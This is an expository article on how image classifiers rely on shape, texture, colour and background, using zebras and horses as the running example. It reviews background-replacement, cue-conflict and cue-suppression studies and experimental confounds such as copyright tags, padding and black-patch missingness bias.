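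For the main test, they took 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 kinds of scene, and combined them with up to four cut-outs from every class to produce 953,862 images. They scaled each object to roughly half the image's width or height and placed it at random, so a horse could easily appear in the sky. They ran 35 networks on these images, including CNNs, Vision Transformers and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

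Before combining objects with backgrounds, the researchers tested each separately on six of the networks. Given only the background, the networks chose the right label 13.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. About a quarter of the wrong labels were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object, compared with 2.9 per cent when the researchers shuffled the object labels. Some of the remaining errors were arguably correct, because ImageNet has classes such as "seashore" and "valley" that describe the scenery.

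The networks scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects alone, placed on black, white or random noise, than on the original photographs. The drop was similar on all three backgrounds, which suggests that it isn't specific to black. It still includes any effect that cutting out the objects had on them.

On the combined images, accuracy fell steadily as the rank increased. All 35 networks were less accurate on the 25 farthest ranks than on the 25 nearest, by between 9 and 19 points, with an average of 14.5. Like the background gap, this measure compares pasted images with other pasted images, so the accuracy lost to pasting itself cancels out.

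Pasting could still explain the decline if remote classes had smaller objects or worse cut-outs. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the images, including position, size and the complexity of the outline, and found that none had a correlation with rank above 0.027. The size of the object's box contributed most to the decline, at less than 0.4 points. Allowing each background and each cut-out its own level of difficulty reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so roughly a third of the raw figure seems to reflect which objects were placed at which distances. To test the effect of visible seams, they measured the jumps in brightness and colour along the edges of objects in a separate sample of 30,000 images. Accounting for these jumps changed the slope by less than half a per cent.

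These controls can't remove the fit between a particular object and a particular scene. A zebra cut from a sunlit photograph may match the light on a savanna better than the light in a kitchen, and that fit will tend to vary with distance. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Some decline along the scale is expected from the way it was built. If two classes have similar weights, the same features raise both logits, so grass that supports "zebra" will tend to support the classes near it too. Eight of the ten networks used to build the scale were also among the 35 tested, but this overlap didn't cause the decline, since networks from unrelated families still lost 13.3 points. Scales built from three other networks, which had learned their features without labels, gave a decline of 12.0 points when combined, though those scales still needed ImageNet labels for their final layer.

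Other definitions of distance gave different results. When Bersch and colleagues ranked classes by how alike their photographs look, by CLIP's encoding of their names or by their places in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, average accuracy fell at first and then rose as distance increased. "Semantic distance" in the paper's title therefore has a narrow meaning. The paper found that a scene lowers accuracy most when the classifier relies on different features to recognise the original object and the new one. This doesn't mean that combinations a person would find stranger are always harder.

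Accuracy tended to fall with distance in 184 of the 260 backgrounds, and was flat or tended to rise in the other 76. The backgrounds with the strongest interference were mostly nature scenes, while roads, rooms and other human surroundings more often had weak or reversed effects. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that natural scenes look more alike and so create firmer expectations.

If the pattern holds for zebras and horses, a savanna background should impair recognition of a horse more than a stable background impairs recognition of a zebra. The published results average over object classes, so they can't show whether this happens, which is a good reason to report the two cases separately.

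#### Evidence that gets lost inside the network

In part of their work, Bersch and colleagues examined the internals of ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer that divides an image into 196 square patches and passes information between them. One extra set of activations collects information from the patches and is used to produce the label. The researchers applied the class weights to each patch separately to see which class that patch indicated.

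In 14.1 per cent of 75,000 combined images, the network's answer was wrong even though at least 20 patches pointed to the correct class. The object was readable from the activations in these cases, but the output did not use it. The correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7 per cent of them. A rule that swapped the first and second answers when the evidence for the second was compact and the two answers scored similarly raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers chose its thresholds on the same images.

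This accounts for only some of the harm. Most of the decline with distance came from images in which few patches pointed to the object. The patches are also a rough guide to location, because by the last layer each contains a lot of information from the others. In the clearest successes, an average of 142 of the 196 patches pointed to the object's class, although the objects covered only about a tenth of the image.

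### Zebras on twenty backgrounds

Zebra is one of the 33 classes in COVAR, an image set that Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) describe in *Concept Regions Matter*. They made it partly because the animals in CounterAnimals, an earlier set showing animals in usual and unusual settings, differ in pose and viewpoint as well as background. "What heat maps of important pixels can show" discusses this criticism. They took 50 ImageNet photographs per class and used an image generator to put the subject of each on 20 backgrounds, from a desert to a living room, which gave 1,000 edited images per class.

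CLIP ViT-B/16 classified each image by comparing it with the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy averaged 23.78 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the originals. The drop varied widely by class. Chimpanzee, sea anemone and warplane lost little or nothing, while alligator lizard, slug and water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, each lost more than 50 points. The drop also depended on the version of CLIP. Barn spider lost about 20 points with ViT-B/16 and about 80 with ViT-B/32, which divides the image into larger patches.

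Agarwal and colleagues place zebra among the classes with smaller drops in accuracy, both in this version of CLIP and in others. They also flipped, rotated, shifted and cropped the images with new backgrounds, and changed their viewpoint. Over these sets, zebra accuracy averaged about 5 points below its level on the original photographs. Across all classes, cropping was the only one of these further changes that tended to improve accuracy, so the change of background alone probably lowered zebra accuracy by about 5 points or less.

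Two of the 20 backgrounds, savanna and open grassland, are normal places for a zebra, but including them can't have lowered the average loss much. Even if the loss on those two were zero, the average for the other 18 would be only a ninth larger than the overall average.

These drops need more caution than the background gap because they are measured against unedited photographs. COVAR has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, in which the editor replaces one savanna with another, so the 23.78-point drop includes the effect of any damage the generator did to the animals. On ImageNet-9, a comparison with unedited photographs gave a much larger figure than the background gap. The problem is less serious for a class that lost very little accuracy, such as zebras. Unless the generator made the zebras easier to recognise, for instance by sharpening their stripes, the new settings can't have reduced accuracy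 by more than the small drop measured.

There is some evidence that CLIP's errors came from the new backgrounds themselves as well as from the loss of the original ones. On images with a railway track in the background, its most frequent predictions included "locomotive" and "bullet train", whatever the object. Cropping the edited images raised the accuracy of OpenAI's original ViT-B/16 from 52.2 to 54.8 per cent. Cropping can't restore the original background, so the gain must come from removing some of the new one or from making the object larger.

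Shrinking the animal had a far greater effect. Agarwal and colleagues extended the scene around it by a factor of up to eight, so that the animal became a small part of the picture. Zebra accuracy fell by almost 30 points, close to the smallest loss of any class, about 25. This loss can't be attributed to the background alone, because shrinking the animal also erases its stripes. In the side-on zebra described earlier, the stripes repeat every 9 pixels, so an eightfold reduction would squeeze each dark and light pair into about one pixel and turn the coat grey.

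### The coat moves with the animal

Apart from such accidents, every test in this section leaves the animal intact. A zebra cut out and pasted into a beach or living room scene keeps its stripes, outline and upright mane, and if the network still recognises it, any of them could be responsible. Accuracy on the animal alone has the same limitation, because it measures the combined effect of everything inside the outline.

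The tests also measure the effect of the background only for a striped animal. In the two-cue notation, placing zebras on different backgrounds estimates *f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) but not *f*(0,1) − *f*(0,0), so it can't detect the "either" classifier described earlier. COVAR has no horses to put on its savanna background, but its farmyard background is a good test of a zebra in a horse's usual setting.

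The small loss for zebras could mean that the network recognises the coat so easily that the background rarely matters. It is equally consistent with a network that recognises the body and would have done just as well with the stripes painted out. To find out which is true, an experimenter has to change the coat and leave the background alone.

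## Measuring reliance on stripes and other texture

A direct way to change an animal's coat is to fill its outline with the surface of something else. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) did this with 40 silhouettes, half of them animals and half man-made objects. The images included a camel with zebra stripes, a teapot with golf-ball dimples and an airplane with otter fur, all without scenery. The researchers showed them to VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

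### A camel in zebra stripes

The teapot became the best-known example. Li (2019), in *UCLA researchers discover new limits of machine learning*, reported that VGG-19 gave "golf ball" a probability of 38.75 per cent and "teapot" 0.41 per cent. Wolpert's article for the University of California added that the network's first choice was correct, meaning that it matched the shape, for only five of the 40 objects. The first choice matched the texture for four objects, and for the other 31 it was something else, such as "hatchet" for the airplane covered in otter fur. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, describes the networks as having classified by texture when shape and texture conflicted, a stronger claim than these counts support.

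The case for texture is better when the animals are considered separately:

| VGG-19's response | 20 animals | 20 man-made objects |
|---|---|---|
| Images where the shape label beat the texture label | 3 | 14 |
| Mean probability of the shape label (%) | 1.75 | 17.90 |
| Mean probability of the texture label (%) | 3.73 | 3.22 |
| Mean rank of the shape label among 1,000 | 330.5 | 86.7 |
| Mean rank of the texture label among 1,000 | 65.3 | 249.95 |

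For each of the 20 animals, VGG-19's first choice didn't match the animal's shape, so it didn't put "camel" first for the striped camel. Whatever it answered, we can't learn much about zebras from one image. An answer of "zebra" would show that stripes can outweigh a camel's outline, but a horse's outline is much closer to a zebra's and would conflict less with that answer.

Baker and colleagues also tested the same silhouettes filled with plain black. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for seven of the 20 animals, compared with one of 20 when the silhouettes were filled with the surface of something else. The foreign surface so reduced recognition by more than the loss of the animal's own coat can explain. Plain black is not a neutral baseline, though, because the results also depended on color. Across all 40 silhouettes, the network had the right label in its top five for 20 in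 black on white, nine in red on white and seven in white on black.

In another experiment, they rearranged the parts of six black silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. One was a camel with a leg attached to its back and its tail in front of its head. "Camel" stayed among the network's top five answers, while only 40 per cent of people recognised the animal after seeing it for one second. When the researchers gave the intact outlines sawtooth edges, the network failed but people had no difficulty. They concluded that such networks use local pieces of contour but not global shape.

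They also suspected that the networks do not distinguish an object's outer boundary from any other edge, which would make texture and local shape hard to separate in a zebra.

### Cue conflict by style transfer

Networks may fail on silhouettes simply because silhouettes look unlike the photographs used in training. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted cue-conflict images with more natural statistics. They made them by *style transfer*, which uses a trained network to combine the content of one image with the texture of another.

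The method records how strongly each filter responds at each position in the content image. For the texture image, it records which filters respond together, using a table called a Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}\,F_{jp}$$

Here $F_{ip}$ is the response of filter *i* at position *p*. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which kinds of pattern the image contains, but not where they are. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses resemble those of the content image and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture image. With a horse as content and a patch of zebra coat as texture, the result would be a horse drawn in stripes, probably with stripes across the sky too.

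Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images this way from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images. They used only photographs and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The *shape bias* is the share of shape answers among those that matched either cue:

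$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

It was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

This score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that chose the shape's class for 11 images in 100, the texture's class for 39 and something else for 50 would have a shape bias of 22 per cent, the same as a network that chose shape for 22 and texture for 78. This matters because many of the images were hard for both people and networks, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

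One reason a classifier might rely on texture is that small patches predict ImageNet labels well. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50, called a BagNet, that can use only windows of 9 by 9 pixels and can't learn how distant parts of the image are arranged. The correct label was among its top five answers for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. On the side-on zebra described earlier, whose stripes repeat every 9 pixels, such a window holds one dark stripe and one light one. The BagNet's accuracy shows how much information the patches contain, but an ordinary network may use more than patches.

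They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after repainting every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Local texture then no longer predicted the label, and the network's shape bias rose to 81 per cent. The preference for texture was therefore not built into the architecture. But this network labelled 60.2 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs.

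### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object that these images don't isolate texture, because style transfer also brings over colours and pieces of contour. A patch of zebra coat would supply black, white and the edges of stripes, and a network that labels the image "zebra" may be using any of them.

They also object that the texture covers the background as well as the object. CNNs combine evidence from across the image, so the texture class gets a stronger signal because its texture fills more of the image. Baker and colleagues kept the texture inside the object's outline, and texture beat shape on 23 of 40 images, a much narrower lead than in the style-transfer experiment. This comparison is only a rough check, because the two experiments used different images and somewhat different networks. For animals, texture still won 17 times out of 20, so the background texture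 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Their remaining objection is that participants clicked on icons showing silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure. This could have inflated the human score of 95.9 per cent, but it can't explain why networks scored so low. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but they also changed the images, so their results don't show how much the icons mattered.

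### Weakening one cue at a time

Instead of making two cues compete, Burgert and colleagues weaken one and measure how much accuracy is lost. They use two edits for each kind of cue:

| Cue | Main edit | Alternative edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | cut the image into squares and shuffle them | rotate each square in place |
| Texture | bilateral filter, which smooths while keeping strong edges | Gaussian blur, which smooths everything |
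| Colour | convert to greyscale | shuffle the colour channels |

A three-by-three grid disrupts the overall shape but leaves many parts whole, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts. The comparison with people used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and picked a name or "not clear". Each person saw only one version of any photograph. A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5.

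The score for this comparison is a simple ratio of the accuracy on edited images to the accuracy on the originals. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues also subtract the accuracy expected by chance:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Correcting for guessing makes little difference with 16 classes but a large difference with two. If a zebra-or-horse classifier's accuracy falls from 100 to 60 per cent, the plain ratio is 0.60. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the corrected ratio is only 0.20.

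These are the plain ratios for people and some of the networks:

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| DeiT | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 |
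| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that the cue-conflict results may have reflected this. The figure of 0.276 is good evidence that the networks don't use only texture. Shuffling leaves the contents of each square intact, so a network that used only texture should have kept most of its accuracy. Dropping the 0.5 threshold and taking the highest-scoring category raises the figure only to 0.361.

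The comparison between 0.276 and 0.795 is less secure because the two edits differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, averaged over 800 ImageNet photographs, the six-by-six shuffle left a shape score of 0.176 and the bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.521, where 1 means no loss. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Gaussian blur removes more texture, leaving a score of 0.349, but it also reduces the shape score to 0.662. In wider experiments on photographs, medical images and aerial images, the alternative edits gave broadly similar results, so the ranking doesn't depend on one filter.

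Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied these edges from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an eight-by-eight grid, the false edges alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.540, while full shuffling reduced it to 0.069. Nearly half of the loss could therefore come from the false edges, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.911 with the false edges alone and 0.347 with full shuffling, so false edges explain much less of its loss.

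The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the basic one but kept more than twice as much accuracy after the six-by-six shuffle. Burgert and colleagues attribute the difference to better training, but warn that some training methods resemble the test. The modern recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. A network trained this way may have learned to cope with square edges and missing pieces without becoming less reliant on local shape in ordinary photographs.

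They acknowledge other limits. The edits only weaken a cue, and shape, texture and colour can't be fully separated. Most of the photographs were those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and networks may rely on different cues in harder ones, such as the distant herds discussed earlier.

### Why zebra is an exception

When Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the mean relative accuracy was 0.24 after the six-by-six shuffle and 0.62 after the bilateral filter. They found greater reliance on local shape than on texture in 88.0 per cent of classes. Zebra is an exception, with unusually low reliance on local shape, but they don't give its score.

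A network that still labels a shuffled zebra photograph a zebra could be using either the stripes or the grassland. In an image 224 pixels wide, each square of the six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels across. A square cut from the flank of the side-on zebra would contain about four dark stripes, which shuffling would leave intact, and a square cut from the savanna would still contain grass. All four of the toy classifiers described earlier would therefore still label the shuffled photograph a zebra.

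One reason to think the network relies heavily on the stripes is that ImageNet also contains gazelles, impalas and other animals that people photograph on grassland, so grass is poor evidence for zebra. Another is that the other exceptions include corn, stone wall, guacamole and bookstall, whose surfaces look much the same after shuffling. Neither point rules out a network that needs grass as well as stripes, like the "both" classifier. Photographs of guacamole or a stone wall also tend to show little background, whereas photographs of zebras often show a lot. To separate the two cues, an experimenter would have to replace the grassland before shuffling the squares.

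Zebra isn't on the researchers' list of classes with unusually high reliance on texture, which includes Chesapeake Bay retriever, stingray and bath towel. The list gives only representative examples, so zebra may have been left off. Or the bilateral filter may not remove the stripes.

### Whether the filter removes stripes

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Neighbours of a similar colour get more weight, so the filter flattens slight variations but tends to keep a sharp boundary. If *d* is the difference in colour between two pixels, the weight is

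$$w = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Burgert and colleagues set σ to 170 and used a neighbourhood about 12 pixels across. They also weighted pixels by distance, but at their setting this weight hardly varies over so small an area. The following calculation uses idealised stripes, not photographs.

Suppose that the dark stripes have a value of 40 in each colour channel and the light ones 210, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. OpenCV, an image-processing library whose parameter names match those in the paper, adds the differences across the three channels, which gives 510. A light pixel then has a weight of only 0.011 in the average for a dark pixel. If the neighbourhood is half dark and half light, the fraction of the original contrast that remains is

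$$\frac{1-w}{1+w}$$

This comes to about 98 per cent, so even narrow stripes would survive almost unchanged. If neighbouring blades of grass differ by 20 in each channel, the weight is 0.94 and only about 3 per cent of the contrast remains. On these assumptions, the edit meant to suppress texture would almost erase the fine texture of the grass but leave the zebra's stripes.

The result for narrow stripes depends on how the software measures colour. If it compared brightness alone, the difference between the stripes would be 170 and the weight 0.61, which would leave about a quarter of the contrast. Broad stripes would survive in either case. Each stripe in the close-up described earlier is about 18 pixels wide, so a neighbourhood centred on one contains only one colour. Gaussian blur wouldn't remove these stripes either. At the published setting, it would keep about 94 per cent of the contrast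 in a smooth pattern that repeats every 37 pixels, compared with 38 per cent for one that repeats every 9.

A network that still recognises zebras after this kind of filtering may therefore depend heavily on stripes. A better test is to cover the stripes with grey, as in the image pairs made for the study of insect vision, because the experimenter can see whether the stripes are gone.

### Zebra compared with what?

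How much a network relies on a cue also depends on which classes it has learned to separate. *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained small networks on sets of four animals. One set contained pig, cat, dog and lion, all of which the paper describes as hairy. The other contained pig, hippopotamus, walrus and sea lion, of which only the pig is hairy. The study then smoothed the texture of the pig photographs with an edge-preserving filter.

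Their score simplifies to the same ratio of accuracies that Burgert and colleagues use. In two kinds of network, ResNet and DenseNet, smoothing harmed recognition of the pig more when the alternatives were the hippopotamus, walrus and sea lion. In a similar test, blurring the edges of a fox harmed recognition more when the alternatives were a rabbit, a horse and a bear than when they were dogs and a wolf, whose shapes are closer to the fox's.

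The pig result has two possible explanations. The networks may have learned to give hair more weight because it distinguished the pig from the other animals. Smoothing may also have made the pig look more like a hippopotamus, whereas the first set had no smooth-skinned animal to confuse it with. Removing a zebra's stripes creates the same ambiguity. If horse is the only alternative, a plain coat is evidence for "horse" as well as a lack of evidence for "zebra".

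Another experiment by Dai and colleagues is closer to telling zebras from horses, because it compared a lion with a cheetah, a tiger and a cat, which have similar shapes but different coats. Weakening the lion's texture hurt classification more than weakening its shape. When the other animals were a bear, a rabbit and a monkey, slightly blurring the lion's edges did more harm than slightly smoothing its texture. Heavier blurring reversed the order, apparently because it created new edges. The networks were small, with 1,500 training images and 50 validation images reported for each task, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

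Under the training rule described earlier, the features a network uses depend on which classes it has to tell apart. In a network trained only on zebras and horses, a feature that responds to four legs gains zebra weight on zebra photographs, then loses most of it on horse photographs. Features that respond to stripes keep most of their zebra weight, as do features that respond to savanna grass if the horses stand in paddocks. We therefore expect such a network to use coat and background much more than outline.

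Ge, Xiao and colleagues also found that texture was the main feature for distinguishing a zebra from other quadrupeds, for both people and their model. The model computes shape, texture and colour separately before combining them, which makes their contributions easier to compare. The result shows that texture is useful for the task, but an ordinary CNN may not use it to the same extent.

A network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes has to separate zebras from many other things. Stripes help distinguish a zebra from a sorrel horse or a gazelle. Tigers are striped too, so colour and head shape help tell them from zebras, and legs help tell a zebra from a striped cloth. The network may therefore give body features some weight in its zebra score, even though they do little to separate zebras from horses.

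Even when we compare only this network's zebra and sorrel logits, its features and weights still come from training on 1,000 classes. The comparison doesn't show effects on the other 998. If removing the stripes lowers the zebra logit by 6 and leaves the sorrel logit unchanged, zebra's margin over sorrel falls by 6. The network's top prediction might become "hartebeest", which a test limited to zebra and horse would miss.

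### Models that take their labels from text

CLIP compares an image with whatever class names it is given, so an experimenter can change the competing classes without retraining it. In the suppression test, it came closest to people, keeping 0.758 of its accuracy when local shape was weakened and 0.949 when texture was weakened. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on images paired with language encourages more human-like use of cues. They also cite a 2025 paper by Paul Gavrikov and others, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, as evidence that vision-language models use shape more like people do.

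The suppression scores alone don't show that CLIP's results came from training with language. CLIP also learned from 400 million image-text pairs, far more images than ImageNet contains. DeiT, a transformer trained without text, scored 0.730 when local shape was weakened, only slightly less than CLIP. Two systems can also lose the same amount of accuracy while making different mistakes.

The wording of the labels may also affect the result. CLIP turns each label into a list of numbers and scores an image by how closely the image's features match that list. Replacing "a zebra" with "a black-and-white striped animal" leaves the image features unchanged but can alter how much the stripes add to the score, so painting out the stripes could have a larger effect with the second label. An experimenter comparing coats should keep the wording fixed within each comparison, then repeat the comparison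 with several wordings that don't mention the coat.

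## Confounds in photographs and in edited images

A *confound* is something that varies together with the cue under test and could produce the same result. If most of the horses in a collection have riders and none of the zebras do, a network that separates the two groups may be using the riders. Editing the photographs can remove such a difference but may add another, such as a rough edge around a pasted animal.

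### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known confound in horse photographs is a copyright tag. For years, researchers compared classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, including horse but not zebra. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the set's makers gathered the photographs automatically from Flickr, and many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

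*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on this set. One was a neural network trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the edge patterns in small patches, across the whole image and within several fixed parts of it, and computes a weighted sum of the results. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks photographs of a class above all others. For horses, it was 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier, so on this evidence the two were about equally good at finding horses.

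The researchers then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels of the image. On a photograph of a horse, the network's map highlighted the animal. In the Fisher vector classifier's map, almost all the relevance was in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found the tag when they looked closely. The average map over a sample of horse photographs was also brightest there.

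In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20 per cent of the horse photographs. The tags occurred in both the training and the test photographs, so a classifier that used them was more accurate on the test as well.

When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse only after they added the tag. Finally, they compared horse test photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged photographs, whereas the tag made little difference to the network.

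The edits are better evidence than the heat maps because they change the tag and almost nothing else. But the tag can't explain all of the classifier's success, since four fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one. To find out what else it used, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's heat maps by similar patterns. Two groups showed the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. Another showed a horse with its rider, and the last showed wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding competition.

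An experimenter who replaced the backgrounds without noticing the tag would have removed it along with the paddock, and the loss of accuracy would have looked like reliance on paddocks. Covering only the tag exposes this mistake, but the experimenter must already suspect the tag. Testing the classifier on horse photographs from a different source is a more general check, because an unknown tag, watermark or camera setting is unlikely to recur there. But a drop in accuracy on the new source doesn't identify the cause, since the horses and their surroundings will differ too.

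The network may have avoided this confound because of its earlier training. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that it had already learned features for zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet, so it had less to learn from the smaller set. A network trained from scratch on a few thousand images of zebras and horses wouldn't start with those features.

The same sorting method found a different fault in the network. The researchers had made each photograph square by repeating its border pixels to fill the empty strips. Aeroplanes often appear against a clear sky, so the strips in their photographs were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat plain strips as evidence for "aeroplane". Filling the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other filling the researchers tried. In photographs without an aeroplane, strips in a suitable plain colour raised the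 score.

Padding could also differ between photographs of zebras and horses. A wide photograph of a zebra on the savanna would gain a strip of sky at the top and a strip of grass at the bottom, while an upright portrait of a horse would gain strips at the sides. If the network used these strips to tell the animals apart, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it used the scene itself. Repeating the test with another kind of padding would show which it used.

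### Riders, herds and red-brown coats

Riders and fences lie outside a horse's outline and therefore count as background. But a cut-out of a ridden horse often includes the rider's legs, which cover part of its flank. If the experimenter pastes that cut-out onto a beach and the network still outputs "horse", the label may be due to the rider rather than the animal. If the experimenter removes the rider together with the paddock, any effect of the rider looks like an effect of the paddock. Removing only the rider separates the two effects. A saddle is inside the outline, like the striped blanket discussed earlier, and needs its own test so that its effect isn't mistaken for that of the coat.

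Comparing different photographs with and without an object is less reliable than erasing the object from the same photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the neural network did better on horses with hurdles, which suggested that it used the hurdles. But these horses were jumping towards the camera, so they also looked unusually tall and narrow. The network's heat maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees but not the hurdles. Heat maps have their own problems, so it would be safer to erase the hurdle from each photograph and see whether the score changes. Matching the photographs by pose would also help, but there may be few photographs of horses facing the camera in mid-jump without a hurdle.

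The rest of a zebra's herd is also part of the background, so replacing the background removes the herd's stripes along with the grass, and an experimenter may attribute the effect of both to the savanna. Using photographs of solitary zebras avoids this problem. So does painting out the herd and leaving the grass, if the experimenter measures the effect of that edit separately from the effect of changing the scenery.

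Wildebeest and giraffes can cause a similar error if they often appear in photographs with zebras. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their network relied on the surroundings most for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together. A network may likewise learn to treat a giraffe as evidence for a zebra, and a test on images of empty savanna would not detect this.

Coat colour affects the zebra margin (the zebra logit minus the sorrel logit) because ImageNet's sorrel horses are red-brown. If a network uses stripes, covering them with grey should lower its zebra logit but may barely change the sorrel logit, because sorrels are not grey. The margin then falls less than it would if the animal had been painted red-brown, and an experimenter could overestimate how much the network relies on the body or the background. Converting horse photographs to greyscale can cause the opposite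 error by lowering the sorrel logit, which raises the zebra margin even though no stripes have appeared. Painting the same zebra grey, black and red-brown in turn would show how much of the result depends on colour.

Differences in camera distance can hide an effect of the background. A classifier that uses the background might still be equally accurate on zebras in zoo enclosures and zebras on the savanna, because visitors can photograph zoo zebras from much closer, and the larger, sharper stripes may make up for the missing grassland. Cropping the savanna photographs until the animals are equally large creates another problem, because it removes much of the grassland.

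The effect of such cropping also varies between networks. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre of each photograph improved accuracy for every ImageNet-trained network they tested but not for CLIP, which seemed to need some of the surroundings. So it is better to choose photographs in which the animals already fill similar shares of the frame.

### Silhouettes, seams and filled holes

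Blacking out a zebra leaves a zebra-shaped hole, as in the No-FG images, so an answer of "zebra" doesn't show that the grassland alone was enough to produce it. A useful control is to cut the same hole in a photograph of an empty beach. If the zebra score rises there too, the hole caused the rise. An experimenter can also cover every animal with a rectangle of one fixed size, which hides the animal's outline and proportions but also hides more of the background.

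Seams left by pasting can mimic an effect of the background, so the background gap is measured by comparing pasted images with other pasted images. A test of the coat needs the same precaution. If the experimenter pastes stripes onto a horse, the comparison image should be a horse with a plain coat pasted on in the same way, rather than the untouched photograph.

Inpainting the hole avoids both the silhouette and the unnatural patch of black. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends inpainting and blurring for removing information, and warns that a fixed colour doesn't necessarily remove it. But an inpainting network may draw an animal back in, and Xiao and colleagues avoided such tools because of this risk. A zebra-shaped gap between two gazelles could become a third gazelle, or a blurred zebra. If the classifier then answered "zebra", it would seem to be relying on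 the grassland when it could be responding to the redrawn animal.

Someone has to check the filled images for such cases, but a human viewer may miss faint traces. To measure their effect, the experimenter can inpaint a patch of empty savanna of the same size and leave the zebra in place. This edit removes no cue of interest, so any fall in the zebra margin is an estimate of the harm from inpainting itself.

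### Why black patches can mean "crossword puzzle"

People can see that a black or grey patch means something is missing, but a CNN processes the patch as part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting error *missingness bias*. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out an increasing number of patches. When half the patches were black, a ResNet-50 gave many of the photographs the same few unrelated labels, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled one photograph of a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

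The network's predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the original subject. Other colours and fillings led to similar conclusions, so replacing black with grey would not reliably fix the problem.

If an experimenter blacks out patches of a zebra's flank and the network answers "crossword puzzle", the experimenter might conclude that it needed the coat, when the black squares themselves caused the error. Blacking out an equal number of patches of grass provides a comparison. If the answer changes just as often, the experiment provides little evidence that the network relies on stripes. The arrangement of the patches also matters. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, removing pixels at random can disturb a prediction more than removing them in an orderly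 way, so a single black rectangle may disturb it less than scattered squares of the same total area.

One of two remedies Jain and colleagues tested was to retrain the ResNet-50 on images with half their patches missing at random. The retrained network's answers were much more stable when patches were removed, but it may use different cues from the original.

The other remedy works only for Vision Transformers, which turn each patch into a separate set of numbers called a token. The researchers deleted the tokens of the missing patches before the network processed them, so it received no black squares. Without retraining, the network often kept its original answer even after losing large parts of the image. When its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old.

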